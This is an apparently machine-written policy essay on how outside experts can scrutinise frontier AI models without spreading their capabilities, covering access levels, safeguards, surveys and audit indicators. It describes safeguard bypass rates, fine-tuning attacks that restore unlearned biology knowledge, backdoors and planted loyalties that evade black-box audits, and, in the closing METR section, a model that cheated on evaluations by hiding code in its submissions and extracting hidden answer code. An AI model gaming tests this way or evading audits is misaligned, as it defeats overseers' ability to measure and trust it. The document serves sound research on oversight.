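# Expert Scrutiny of the Most Powerful AI Models Without Spreading Their Capabilities

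## What is an intermediate policy goal, and what does this one ask for?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they know far more about those models than anyone outside. One proposed remedy is external scrutiny, in which people the developer does not employ examine a model or the developer's practices. But some models may be able to help a user make a weapon or break into computer networks, and an outsider who can study such a model closely may also be able to copy it, leak it, or publish something that helps others build one like it. The policy goal is therefore for outside experts to examine the most powerful models without spreading the capabilities that make those models dangerous.

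### Between an aim and a measure

People who work on AI policy call this kind of goal an intermediate goal. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, published by the think tank Rethink Priorities in March 2023, defines it as a goal for reducing extreme AI risk that is "more specific and directly actionable than a high-level goal", such as reducing the risk of an existential accident, yet "less specific and directly actionable than a particular intervention". Its examples from global health are better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy rates in sub-Saharan Africa. A funder who adopted one of these goals would still have to choose which laboratory or school to pay, but could rule out many other projects.

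In AI policy, "reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI" is a high-level aim. Expert scrutiny without the spread of capabilities is an intermediate goal that serves this aim, and an intervention is a specific way to pursue that goal. One possible intervention is a research API, an interface through which approved researchers send requests to a model that stays on its owner's machines. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) suggests that companies, a government body or a partnership of the two could build one. The intermediate goal is useful because an intervention can be carried out as planned without achieving it. For example, a research API might open on schedule but be too limited to reveal anything that matters.

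Rethink Priorities ran its survey because the field could not agree on which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that commissioned the survey, had said about two years earlier that it was hard to name policy goals that, once achieved, would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. In October and November 2022, the survey team wrote to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance with a view to the long-term future, and 107 replied. The team asked how respondents would feel about funding each of 53 possible goals, and what goals were missing from the list. They also asked for each respondent's "theory of victory" (the main plan by which humanity might manage the technology well), the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, and the likely date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on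 the scale of the industrial revolution.

The public announcement gives neither the 53 goals nor the ratings. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), the survey's authors, cited here by their Effective Altruism Forum usernames, at first sent the summary only to people who asked for it. In July 2023 they opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept their restrictions on sharing its contents. This section therefore uses the survey only for its definition, since there is no public rating of this particular goal. The respondents also came from one school of thought and received the questions before ChatGPT changed the politics of the subject; one of the authors later conceded, in a comment under another copy of the announcement, that readers might notice odd omissions.

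A month after the survey appeared, Muehlhauser (2023) published his own list, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, which contains both halves of the present goal as separate items. He wanted frontier models to be tested, partly by an independent auditor. To limit the models' spread, he also wanted strict information security around them, export controls on them, and funding for defensive security research. He called all of these ideas tentative, said that none had received enough scrutiny, and disclosed that he sat on the board of Anthropic, one of the companies such rules would bind. The present goal joins the two halves and adds a requirement his list does not state, that the testing itself must comply with the security measures. Choosing among such goals is still hard. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, reports that some proposals look excellent until one traces their effects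 through a concrete scenario.

### What there is to examine

A large language model begins as a program that predicts the next fragment of text. Training runs it over an enormous body of writing and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called **weights**, until the predictions improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove any restraints its developer built in. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models of that time at tens of millions of dollars and noted that running a finished model is vastly cheaper. Far more people could therefore misuse such a model than could create one.

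Training can take months, and developers save copies of the model along the way to track its progress. Each saved copy is a **checkpoint**. A reviewer can compare a series of checkpoints to see when an ability first appeared. A late checkpoint is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model, so the danger of theft begins before the model is released or even announced.

**Safeguards** are measures meant to keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse, add filters that check questions and answers, and watch for suspicious use. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* describes how developers layer these measures so that the failure of one does less damage. It also reports tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time.

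Safeguards make a model's capabilities harder to measure. When a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. Evaluators therefore want a **safeguards-off version**, a copy without refusals or filters, which shows roughly what an attacker would get by defeating the safeguards. That also makes it one of the riskiest things a developer can let an outsider use.

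The **chain of thought** is the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. Users first found that models solved problems better when told to think step by step, and developers later trained models to do this unprompted. Reviewers read this reasoning for clues to why a model acted as it did, though the reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

### The goal, clause by clause

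*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* defines external actors as those whom an AI developer does not employ. They may come from government agencies, universities, nonprofits or private firms, and their work includes auditing, measuring capabilities, and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Even a consultant whom the company picks, pays and can dismiss counts as external under this definition. Whether that consultant is free to deliver bad news is a question of independence, which the paper lists among six requirements for scrutiny to work.

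The word *expert* limits who does the scrutiny. Ordinary users do find some faults. Years after OpenAI first released its language model GPT-3, for example, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. But a user who gets a plausible recipe for a toxin cannot judge whether it would work. To assess a biological risk, a reviewer needs to know what different pathogens can do and how people acquire them, and only a few government bodies may have that knowledge. No single team could cover every field in which a general-purpose model might be dangerous. Limiting scrutiny to experts also helps keep the model's capabilities from spreading, because a developer or government can vet a few dozen specialists but not the public.

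*The most powerful models* are hard to define. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. The word "could" matters because someone must decide which models to examine before anyone knows what the examination will find. The paper suggests training computation as a first proxy and cites an estimate of 10^26 arithmetic operations, perhaps more than any model had used at the time. It also notes that its definition is too imprecise for a statute. "Frontier model" can be used more plainly, without reference to danger, to mean a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, whether or not its developer has released it.

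According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, claimed that it surpassed all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and by May had limited its release, saying it was too powerful for the general public. Outside experts can't examine a restricted model by opening a customer account, so they need the company to give them access, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

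### Two meanings of diffusion

The remaining clause is *without diffusing capabilities*. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's project at Rethink Priorities, uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of the products of AI development (trained models, datasets, algorithms, code) from one actor to another, whether by publication, replication, theft or leak. A policy about dangerous capabilities is better served by a slightly different measure, which is whether people can now do something they could not do before. Posting a model's weights gives people new abilities at once, while publishing an algorithm does so only when somebody with enough hardware builds on it.

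Writers on economic policy also use "diffusion" for something they welcome. When IFP, a US think tank, recommends accelerating the diffusion of AI capabilities, it means more computing power and talent for putting AI to use. The scrutiny goal doesn't oppose that, because a hospital, for example, can adopt a model with its safeguards in place without spreading its dangerous capabilities.

People who fear diffusion may fear that a capability will reach people who would misuse it, or that it will reach rival developers. Cottier (2022), in *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, distinguishes the two. If more actors can build or run advanced systems, more of them can do harm on purpose. Knowledge passing between developers speeds up the whole field, and somebody may release a system too early. Policy discussions tend to treat these concerns as one. *Frontier AI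 Regulation* quotes Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who in a single answer called for rules against open release that lets models be "misused by others" and against sharing them with "our competitors".

The protections differ because the recipients lack different things. A criminal group lacks a working model that will answer its questions. A description of how the developer trained the model is of little use to a group without the money, chips and staff to repeat the work. A developer therefore protects against misusers by guarding the weights, keeping safeguards on every ordinary account, vetting anyone given access to a version without safeguards, and keeping dangerous answers out of published evaluations.

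A rival company already has chips and staff, so it may gain from facts that would be useless to the criminals, such as the model's size, its training recipe, or even the fact that a certain ability is within reach. It can also collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers did a crude version of this for less than $600, training Meta's LLaMA model on sample answers from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Muehlhauser proposed restrictions on API access for this reason. The natural protections against rivals are limits on the number of queries, confidentiality agreements, and rules about where a reviewer may work next.

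So an arrangement can work against one group and do nothing about the other. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents will not stop a competitor from collecting a million answers about programming, and hiding a model's size from a visiting toxicologist does not protect the public from terrorists. Stolen weights would help both groups, so almost every proposal starts with protecting the weights. The distinction also affects how much to trust a developer's refusal to share information, because the developer has an ordinary commercial motive for keeping secrets from competitors and can easily present it as a concern about public safety.

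### Why people want each half

The argument for outside scrutiny begins with incentives. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* notes that tobacco companies concealed data showing that their products were harmful for about fifty years. The comparison shows that an industry can behave this way, but hardly establishes that AI companies do. The paper's second argument does not assume bad faith. Developers may have reasons not to look very hard for faults that would delay a product, and even an earnest search will miss some, because a general-purpose model can behave in too many ways for one organisation to test. Outsiders bring different expertise and motives. The incentive problem has persisted since 2023. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's edition of the international report, lists among the report's findings that companies' economic incentives hinder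 transparency.

Support for the principle is broad. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues polled 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in 2023. Almost all (98%) agreed at least somewhat that AI companies should commission third-party model audits and red-teaming, and 84% agreed that independent researchers should have API access to models already on the market. Neither result settles how deep the access should go.

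The argument for containment is that a developer can add safeguards to a model that runs only on its own machines, or withdraw it altogether, but cannot recall copies from other people's computers. The clearest early case of a leak is Meta's LLaMA. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights. Within about a week, users had posted them on several websites, in breach of the terms.

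Containment is also temporary. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI published its work, and that an equally good one was free to download after 23 months. By November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, models with downloadable weights trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. This sort of secrecy delays diffusion by months, and its value depends on what defenders do in that time. *Frontier AI Regulation* compares it to security researchers' practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has issued a fix. Diffusion also has benefits. The Rethink Priorities report counts closer scrutiny of the leading developers among them, so a rule that stopped all diffusion would also prevent some of the scrutiny that the goal is meant to secure.

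*Frontier AI Regulation* had already made both demands in 2023. It recommended that external experts examine models, particularly before deployment, and publish their results or pass them to a regulator "while being mindful of privacy, proprietary information, and the risks of proliferation". It gave no rule for cases in which these concerns require leaving something out. Later that year, *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* named a technique, structured access, in which outsiders use a model through a controlled interface that allows chosen operations without giving them the weights.

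## How can the goal be stated and judged?

The current wording makes it too easy to claim that the goal has been met. A developer could invite three professors to spend an afternoon with a model already on sale, keep the weights on its own servers, and announce that outside experts had examined its most powerful system without spreading any capability. Nothing in the wording would prove the announcement wrong. Someone has to settle the details it leaves open before anyone can tell when the goal has not been met.

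### Loose and testable versions

Six parameters matter most: who reviews, which models they review, at what stage, with what access, what follows from a finding, and how much diffusion to tolerate. The table compares a loose version of the goal with a testable one. The figures in the testable version are illustrative, and no government or company has adopted this wording.

| Parameter | Loose version | Testable version |
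|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Independent experts | Two teams; a body outside the developer's control selects and pays them |
| Which models | The most powerful ones | Every general-purpose model that beats the developer's last reviewed model on an agreed set of tests |
| Stage | In good time | Before staff use the model for ordinary work, and again after each major update |
| Access | Adequate | Eight weeks with a safeguards-off version and the training records, on the developer's machines |
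| What follows | The developer takes findings seriously | Findings reach the developer and a regulator on the same day; the developer replies in writing within 30 days and does not widen use before then |
| Diffusion tolerated | As little as possible | No weights leave the developer's systems; at most 30 outsiders hold safeguards-off access; a security panel checks each report before publication |

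A developer could do almost anything and still satisfy the middle column. An inspector with the dates, contracts and access logs could use the right-hand column to show that a developer had failed, and on which point.

A review just before release comes too late for some purposes. Anderljung and colleagues want outsiders involved during training, when their findings could still affect whether the developer continues and how tightly it guards the model. They also want review to continue after release, because users keep finding new abilities, for instance by connecting a model to other software. But developers frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment of AI companies. A goal that mentions only new models would not cover those updates.

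The last row can't sensibly be zero. Anyone who reads the answers of a model with its safeguards off may learn something dangerous, so a rule against all diffusion would forbid the review. But if the row is blank, a developer can cite diffusion to refuse any request it dislikes.

A precise target can be wrong for a particular model or go out of date. Eight weeks may be too long for a minor model and far too short for an unusual one, and a list of agreed tests needs updating. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that AI companies should treat their safety commitments as they treat their products, releasing an early version and improving it. Karnofsky says that waiting for mature standards could take decades, and that critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its commitments than to complain that the first draft lacks rigour.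 The same approach suits the figures in the table, but a developer that is allowed to revise its targets can also lower them to whatever it has already achieved. Someone else should control the revisions, or at least publish each change with the reason for it.

### What good scrutiny requires

Anderljung and colleagues provide a framework for the rows about scrutiny. It is called ASPIRE, after its six requirements: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise.

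Besides the finished product, reviewers may need access to the base model (the model before its developer trains it to behave as an assistant), smaller models from the same family, and the filters around the model. They may also need to be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. A searching attitude means trying to break the model instead of working through a fixed list of tests. Standard tests make results easy to compare, but they become outdated, and companies can design products to pass them, as Volkswagen did with cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing. Reviewers with this attitude resemble scientists more than auditors, and the paper argues that they need rewards for finding faults and legal protection when they search in good faith.

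Proportionality ties the amount of scrutiny to the risk. Aviation regulators, for example, examine a modified aircraft less closely than a new design. An AI regulator has to guess at first what the next model can do, based on earlier ones, and then adjust once results come in. Independence requires the developer to give up some control over who the reviewers are, who pays them, what they may ask and see, and where their results go. Resources include money, computing power and above all time. A 2023 recommendation called for at least six months of outside review before a frontier model's release, about three times as long as the table provides. Expertise has to come from many people.

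These six requirements describe good scrutiny but set no limit on diffusion. A developer that gave its weights to a hundred honest, skilled, independent and well-funded experts would satisfy all of them. Anderljung and colleagues warn that wider access can cause irreversible proliferation, and they would vet reviewers partly on whether they can be trusted with dangerous information. But they leave policymakers to "balance" access against security and do not say where the balance lies. The limit has to come from elsewhere, so it has its own row in the table.

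### Indicators, and how to cheat them

Once the parameters have values, one can track both scrutiny and diffusion. A useful measure of scrutiny is the share of frontier models that outsiders reviewed before the developer's own staff began using them. A measure for diffusion is the number of outsiders who have safeguards-off access, which matters because small risks add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has an independent 0.5% chance per year of leaking something serious. The chance of at least one such leak in a year is then about 10% with 20 people and about 39% with 100.

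A developer could review every model on schedule and still learn nothing if it gives outsiders only two days, or a version that refuses the questions they came to ask. If it alone compiles the list of models, it could also leave a new one off by calling it an update. The headcount is just as easy to game, because ten people may share one login, and one reviewer running an automated script can collect more answers than fifty who type. A developer that blocks all review would have a headcount of zero and so a perfect score on containment. The two figures therefore have to appear together.

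Other possible measures have similar weaknesses. A regulator might track the share of serious findings that received a written reply, but a developer could reply "noted" to all of them. The regulator might instead count known copies of the weights outside the developer's systems, but a developer with poor monitoring will know of fewer copies than one that searches thoroughly.

Indicators built from documents are the easiest to collect and to satisfy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a long list of them. Its data on arrangements for assessing models before deployment come from legal databases, and its records of testing come from model and system cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. These sources show that a rule or a record exists, but not whether the testing was any good.

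*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) addresses part of this problem by having graders check whether independent experts review a safety framework's effectiveness and whether third parties audit how the company carries it out. A safety framework is the document in which a company sets out which dangers it will test for and how it will respond. Only the audit would reveal that a company was ignoring an excellent framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. These sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide, gaps that a simple count of frameworks would have missed.

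Testing the reviewers themselves would give an indicator that is harder to fake. An outside body could train a hidden fault into a model and see how many review teams find it with their usual access. It could also hire specialists to attempt a mock theft through the reviewers' accounts. Both exercises cost money and produce only a sample, but together they directly test whether reviewers can find faults and whether their access could let capabilities spread.

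### From access to decision

Outside review lowers risk when reviewers get adequate access, they find the fault, the finding reaches someone with the power to act, and that person changes a decision. If any of these steps fails, the others achieve little.

Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose a new model has a serious fault. Let the chance of adequate access be 80%. Given access, let the reviewers have a 50% chance of finding the fault. Given a finding, let there be a 90% chance that it reaches someone who can act, and given that, a 20% chance that this person delays or changes the release. The chance that review leads to a changed decision is then

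0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.072,

or about 7%. The result can never exceed the smallest number in the chain, so perfect access, detection and disclosure would still leave it at 20%. Perfect access alone would raise it from 7.2% to 9%. Doubling the chance of action from 20% to 40% would raise it to 14.4%. On these figures a campaigner who spent every effort on better access would be working on the wrong link.

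More reviewers can raise the chance of finding a fault. Anderljung and colleagues suggest engaging several independent teams and paying more to those that expose flaws. If two teams each have an independent 50% chance of finding the fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 75%, which raises the total to 10.8%. The gain is smaller if both teams work under the same restrictions and so miss the same things.

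The calculation also leaves out how the links affect one another. A developer that knows every finding will go to a regulator may offer narrower access, so better disclosure can weaken detection. The calculation can also understate the value of review, because a developer that expects a thorough search may repair the fault beforehand, leaving nothing for the reviewers to find.

### What surveys of experts show

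Experts strongly support outside review in general, but their support is weaker on the details. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) gives the full results of the best documented case, a survey in which 98% of respondents endorsed third-party model audits. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded, and the largest group came from AI companies. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

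Third-party model audits averaged 1.8, near the top. Support was lower for several measures a testable goal would need: 1.3 for third-party audits of a company's governance, 1.2 for independent researchers' access to released models, 1.1 for treating updates like new models, 1.0 for treating internal use like external release, and 0.9 for notifying a state body before deployment. Respondents also backed containment, with 1.6 for protection against espionage and 1.4 for security that would eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. A rule against unsafe open-sourcing (releasing a model for anyone to download when that would be dangerous) averaged 1.3, but 13.7% disagreed with it, one of the highest shares in the survey.

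Agreement averaged 1.39 across all 50 statements, so we learn little from agreement alone and more from the ranking. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. Respondents also did not have to choose between access and security, a choice that the present goal requires.

In a later survey covering several kinds of AI risk, third-party audits before deployment were again among the highest-rated measures. Between 62% and 87% of the experts judged them effective, depending on the risk, compared with 70% to 91% for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. Larger surveys have covered other questions. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes a three-round survey in late 2025, in which the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts how severe and likely 24 categories of risk were and who should deal with them.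 The paper mentions no ranking of remedies, so it is not evidence that those experts support outside audits.

### Is the goal worth the effort?

A measurable goal may still be a bad one. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser explained that his organisation often did not know whether achieving a particular policy goal would help or hurt, which he called "sign uncertainty". For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might shift AI development to states with lower safety standards.

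He illustrated the cost of a gamble with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. To extend his example, suppose the grant has the same 40% chance of success, but a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and only a 40% chance of doing nothing. The expected benefit falls to 20 units, and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000.

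A year later, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he was no more confident. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people who shared his concern for the long-term future, and he reported that they agreed very little on which goals would do more good than harm, perhaps less than a few years before. His colleagues Berger and Oehlsen later quoted his 2020 doubts in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* and described what had changed: faster progress, wider agreement about the worst risks, and early evidence of models misbehaving. They made "visibility" into new capabilities one of three pillars of their funding and listed security measures against unintended proliferation among the work they value. So a funder that was once unsure now supports both halves of the goal, but still calls its approach iterative.

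Muehlhauser's doubts suggest some tests, one of which is whether the goal helps under several views of how AI could go well. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, uses the term "strategic parameters" for the features of the world on which such views differ, such as how AI will advance, who will build it and which policies are workable. Someone who mainly fears losing control of a model wants outsiders to look for warning signs, and probably wants few developers to have such models. Someone who mainly fears terrorists cares more about containment, but still needs reviewers to measure what the model would add to a terrorist's abilities. Someone who fears that a few companies will gain too much power has even more reason to want scrutiny, but containment leaves the power with those companies. The case for scrutiny therefore holds under all three views, though the case for containment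 is weaker under the third.

Whether the goal is achievable depends on how long containment has to last. Containing one model for 18 months looks far more achievable than containing a level of capability indefinitely. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports a survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. By 2035, 54% expect the ability to develop frontier AI to have spread to dozens of states and other actors, while 46% expect it to stay with a few. Only 5% think domestic institutions such as regulators and courts will keep up. Respondents also worried about regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the bodies meant to oversee them. This could undermine any body that selects reviewers.

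Expert scrutiny could also do harm, even if nothing leaks. A poor review may persuade people that a dangerous model is safe, so that they take fewer precautions than if no one had reviewed it. Anderljung and colleagues raise this risk themselves and point to Enron, the energy company whose auditors failed to uncover and report its fraud. The auditors lacked independence from management, had reasons not to criticise it, and followed formulaic standards, while the committee overseeing them lacked expertise and resources.

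One reply is that without outside review the public would still hear assurances, but only from the developer. Reviewers can also limit the damage by stating how much confidence their work supports, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale for this, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and the paper counts that review among the first audits to reach AAL-1. The paper also says that frontier AI auditing in its full sense does not yet exist, and that published descriptions of third-party work often omit the methods. The reply therefore works for a review that publishes its scope, its duration and what the developer withheld, but it works poorly for a press release that says "independently tested", which is all that many readers will see.

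The remaining test is whether a mistake can be undone. A government can close a research API or dismiss a review team within weeks, but nobody can recall copied weights. That favours starting with narrow access and widening it as the protections are shown to work. Narrow access can also lead to irreversible harm if reviewers miss a fault and the developer then releases the weights or the model helps someone carry out an attack. And limits on access may remain after they are no longer needed, because a company that profits from secrecy will defend them. That mistake would be easier to correct if each restriction expired on a set date unless the developer justified it again.

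## What do outside reviewers need to see?

In early 2024, outside reviewers of the leading models mostly had only black-box access, meaning they could enter inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was too little. A reviewer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so finding no fault is weak evidence that none exists. The paper also objected that Google gave no support for its 2021 claim to the European Union that there would "always be better methods" of checking a system than access to its source code. Two years after the paper, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most third-party evaluations still relied on black-box access.

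*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies what a developer can give a reviewer as access to the model, information about the model, or time. More of each can reduce false negatives, where reviewers miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, where they overestimate one.

### Access to the model

With black-box access, reviewers see only what the model writes. In this taxonomy, they may get much more than a customer does: a version without safeguards, checkpoints from different points in training, the raw chain of thought, and control over the filters. They can run standard tests, look for prompts that defeat the safeguards, and compare answers with the filters on and off. But they don't know how the model would respond to inputs they haven't tried. Backdoors, which are behaviours that appear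 only when the input contains a particular trigger, are especially hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors failed to detect a loyalty planted in a model unless they knew whom the model was meant to serve.

Grey-box access also lets reviewers see some internal values, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model would give a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. A reviewer who collects 100 answers has a 99% chance of never seeing it, while one who can read the probabilities can estimate the rate directly. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the reviewer's own data as grey-box access, which can bring back abilities that safety training suppressed. Reviewers can also see the filters' results separately from the model's answers, so they can tell whether a filter or the model stopped a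 request. But they see only the internal values the developer chooses to expose, so they may miss a fault that lies elsewhere.

White-box access lets reviewers examine everything inside the model, including its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the result. Reviewers can use gradients to search for inputs that produce harmful outputs instead of guessing at prompts. They can also change the activations while the model runs, or retrain the model towards an objective they choose.

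White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine reviewers who want to know whether a model adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Reviewers who see only outputs can do no more than collect examples, but those with access to the model's activations can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them, though the classifier may also fail because it is a poor one.

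Researchers don't all use these labels the same way. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as requiring white-box access or a close substitute, while Charnock and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning under grey-box access. A report should therefore list what the reviewers could do.

### Information and time

Some faults are easier to find in the developer's records than in the model. Casper and colleagues call access to these records "outside-the-box" access, and Charnock and colleagues divide it into training data, how the developer deploys the model, and the developer's internal test results and safeguards. The system prompt, for example, contains the developer's standing instructions and may show why the model refused a question.

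A developer might disclose only that its own tests agree with the reviewers' findings, as OpenAI once did for METR, but reviewers can't check such a statement. Full transcripts of those tests would let them see whether the developer had tested the model only with its safeguards on.

Reviewers also need time to use what they get. In one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they can rarely design new tests, build software tools around the model, or repeat failed runs. Deeper access can partly make up for a short review, since a reviewer who can read the model's probabilities needs fewer samples. But even a complete description of the training data would not make a backdoor easy to find through outputs alone.

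Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels. The levels describe what reviewers receive, while the AAL scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how much confidence an audit supports.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including checkpoints, a safeguards-off version, the chain of thought and a switch for the filters | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities and the filters' verdicts | Adds activations, gradients, retraining towards any objective and the filters themselves |
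| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assurances about internal tests, safeguards and their performance | Adds tool settings and detailed internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |
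| Wording in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers may follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can do so in other ways. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and names three standards that might meet the requirement. Charnock and colleagues match each standard to a level.

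Their argument for AL1 relies partly on a rule about monitoring after release that requires developers to give outsiders the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with those versions' chains of thought. They reason that giving evaluators the same access before release would create similar risks and costs, so the Code probably expects it. For AL2, they point out that companies had already offered fine-tuning and word probabilities in some form. They place AL3 beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

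This is their interpretation, and they concede that the Code allows others. AL1 also requires more than companies usually gave at the time, particularly in the number of days, so a company that followed common practice could fall short of the taxonomy's minimum.

### Does deeper access find more?

The clearest experimental evidence comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove biology knowledge that could be dangerous from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added one model that other researchers had already published, for a total of 65 models.

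They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five changed only the input, as a black-box reviewer could. Six tampered with the model by changing its activations or weights. They used a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology to measure how much knowledge returned.

The original model scored 70%. One of the best unlearning methods cut this to 26%, about what guessing would give. The strongest input attack raised the score only to 28%, so a black-box reviewer would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The strongest tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

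On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 models as a private input attack contributed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Fine-tuning needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, so the models are unlikely to have simply relearned the subject. The method that best resisted fine-tuning left a model that struggled to write fluently.

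For a model with downloadable weights, these results measure the danger directly, because an attacker could fine-tune it the same way. For a closed model, they give a cautious estimate of what some undiscovered prompt might extract. That estimate can be too high, since fine-tuning may recover knowledge that no prompt would reach. It can also be too low, as the exceptions among the 65 models show. All 65 were derived from one small model, and Che and colleagues warn that others may behave differently.

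Whether deeper access helps also depends on what the auditor wants to learn. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits, varying the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the auditor's own detector. In one audit, the detector estimated how differently a simple model treated two groups of people. Seeing the model's internals barely helped, because the difference shows up in the model's outputs and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

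For detecting lies, by contrast, a developer could have provided most of the benefit of hidden-layer access by exposing one layer. Hidden layers are the successive stages of computation inside a model. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, using replies that researchers had already labelled as honest or false. They scored each detector by how well it separated lies from honest replies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors without access to the hidden layers averaged 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations. Detectors with access to the layer closest to the output reached 0.92 after 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average.

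The three resources can thus sometimes substitute for one another, so a reviewer and a reluctant developer can negotiate over which ones to share. But basing the terms on a single model is risky. Detectors given only the text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so adding access to the hidden layers helped much more on Mistral.

Some evaluators need only black-box access. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that this is the minimum required, partly because outputs show how the system would behave in practice. That holds when the test resembles ordinary use, unless the model behaves differently during tests.

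### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluation that METR published in June 2026 shows what reviewers can learn with fairly generous black-box access. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to running the model with its Codex software, results from other tests, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

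METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the number of hours a skilled person would need to complete it. METR runs the model on software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to the successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve predicts 50% success.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

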